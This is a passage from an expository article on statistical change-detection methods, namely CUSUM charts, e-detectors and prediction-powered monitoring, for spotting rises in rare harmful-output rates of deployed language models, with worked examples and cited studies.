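which, as *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* explains, makes the sum a scaled version of Abraham Wald's sequential test of one rate against the other. If the developer knows both rates, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay, according to Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*.

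For a doubling of self-harm incidents from two to four a week, k is 2.9, or 3 after rounding. Because C can then take only a few whole-number values, a Markov chain gives the average run length exactly. Knoth, in *pois.cusum.arl*, provides an R function for this calculation. The table compares a CUSUM that has a threshold of 5 with the three-sigma alarm, which sounds at seven incidents in one week:

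| Average number of weeks to an alarm | CUSUM | Seven in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Rate unchanged at 2 | 188 | 221 |
| Rate doubles to 4 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Rate rises to 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The CUSUM detects the doubling almost twice as fast because it accumulates evidence from several moderately high weeks. It has no advantage for a fivefold jump.

The CUSUM's main weakness is that it depends on an estimate of the baseline λ₀. After a year with an expected count of two incidents a week, the developer knows λ₀ only to within about 10%. If the true value is 2.2, a CUSUM designed for a baseline of 2 gives a false alarm every 93 weeks on average, twice as often as intended.

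At low counts, even a perfect baseline leaves a hard trade-off between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. For the rarest failure, 20 weeks of sampling yield as many incidents as one week does for self-harm content. An alarm at four incidents in a 20-week block takes 35 weeks on average to detect a doubling of the incident rate and raises a false alarm about every 2.7 years. A CUSUM on the same blocks, with the design above, would raise a false alarm once in 72 years but would need two years to detect the doubling.

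### Counting the outputs between incidents

Weekly totals discard the timing of incidents within the week. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) proposes a CUSUM for rare events, such as birth defects, that treats every case as a separate trial and updates after each one. For a language model, each labelled output would be a trial. For very rare events, the equivalent is to record the number of outputs between incidents.

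One short gap is weak evidence that the rate has risen. For the rarest failure, gaps average 500,000 outputs, and 1% of them are shorter than about 5,000. If the rate rises tenfold, only 10% of gaps are that short, so an alarm based on single gaps would typically take about ten incidents to sound. A CUSUM of the gaps works better. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both approaches to the fault-free and repair times of escalators. The CUSUM had passed its limit by the 16th observation, even though that limit was set to give only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The chart of single points gave no alarm, even with a limit that allowed one false alarm in 50 observations.

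These charts also depend on an estimated baseline. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) reports simulations in which the average run length had a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 136 with a baseline of 30 events, compared with 369 and 32 with 1,000 events. Collecting 30 incidents takes 15 weeks for self-harm content and almost six years for the rarest failure.

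### Tests that remain valid at every look

Anytime-valid tests replace the simulation with a proof. They work like a bet against the claim that the rate is still acceptable. Each week the developer places one new unit on a rise from λ₀ to λ₁, and that week's count multiplies the total stake:

Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) · e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)) (λ₁/λ₀)^(yₜ)

At the rate λ₀ the multiplier averages exactly one, so the total grows on average only by the new units. Shin and colleagues call such a total an e-detector. They prove that an alarm at M = A has an average run length of at least A, so no simulation is needed. For λ₀ = 2 and λ₁ = 4, the multiplier is e^(−2) · 2^y, which is 0.14 after an empty week and 8.7 after a week with six incidents. With A = 200, four incidents every week trigger the alarm in the seventh week, and ten every week trigger it in the second.

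The guarantee holds for any expected count up to 2, even one that drifts from week to week, because a lower rate makes the bet less favorable, so the developer has to specify an acceptable limit instead of an exact baseline. The counts must still be Poisson, and clustered incidents would make the alarm sound too often.

A detector with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm within m weeks is at most m/A. With A = 200, the bound for the first year is 26%. The paper also gives a version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This version divides a fixed total weight among all future weeks, so it needs more evidence to detect a change that comes late.

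A staged release removes the need for a baseline. If the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and both fail at the same rate, incidents should divide in proportion to traffic, even if the overall rate changes with the time of day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses this idea to build a sequential test for software releases. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024), a streaming company's new code crashed playback, and a similar test on customer support calls detected the difference almost immediately. Rare failures take longer to detect because the test needs several incidents. With an equal split and no change in the failure rate, the probability that five incidents all come from the new model is 1 in 32.

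Other bets can detect changes that nobody specified in advance. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) have an algorithm or a language model use past outputs to propose a feature that may have become more common. The bet's payoff is that feature's score on the next output minus its average score in a calibration set from before any change. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only for very large calibration sets, but 30 examples were enough in their experiments. Thirty outputs would almost never include even the most common failure in the running example, so the method is better suited to detecting changes in ordinary outputs than changes in a rare failure rate.

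### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Most of these tests assume reliable labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to monitoring. This method uses a few true labels to correct the labels a model assigns. At each step of the experiments, the monitor received one output with a true label and 15 without, and a second model labelled all 16. Because true labels keep arriving, the correction remains unbiased when the failure rate changes, unlike a correction based on an old calibration set.

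The monitor tracks the average failure rate since the start of deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. Most experiments allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm. In a separate check on the question-answering task below, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step.

In that task, a small language model answered benchmark questions, and from step 200 the researchers added questions it could not answer. The average failure rate passed the allowed level at step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels sounded an alarm about 250 steps later, at about step 530. The prediction-powered monitor, which also used model labels, took about 220 steps and sounded its alarm at about step 500. Better labelling models shortened the delay more. With the monitor's adaptive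 weighting, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. On an image task, the prediction-powered monitor was about 40 steps faster than the monitor with true labels only, and a monitor with no true labels never sounded an alarm.

These failures were common, but at the self-harm rate of 4 per 100,000, the 500 true labels collected by the time of the alarm would contain 0.02 incidents on average, so the correction would have almost no incidents to use. Averaging since the start also delays alarms when monitoring runs for a long time. If the rate doubles from 4 to 8 after 100 good weeks and the tolerance is 2, the average does not reach the limit until another 100 weeks have passed. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect persistent degradation, and they point to betting methods for the current rate.

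### What a test cannot report

A CUSUM of 5 or a betting total of 200 is evidence that the rate has risen, but neither measures the new rate. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know whether failures rose from 4 to 6 per 100,000 or from 4 to 40, which requires a filter. Some anytime-valid methods give confidence bounds, but these are for the total number of incidents expected since the start, so they are of little use for estimating the current week's rate.

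The test and the filter can run on the same counts, with the test used to raise alarms and the filter to estimate the incident rate. The estimate tends to be too high just after an alarm, because alarms are more likely when chance has pushed the counts up. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists human review, recalibration and suspending a feature among the possible responses. Before taking the more drastic ones, the developer can check the rate on a fresh sample of outputs, which avoids this bias because the sample played no part in triggering the alarm.
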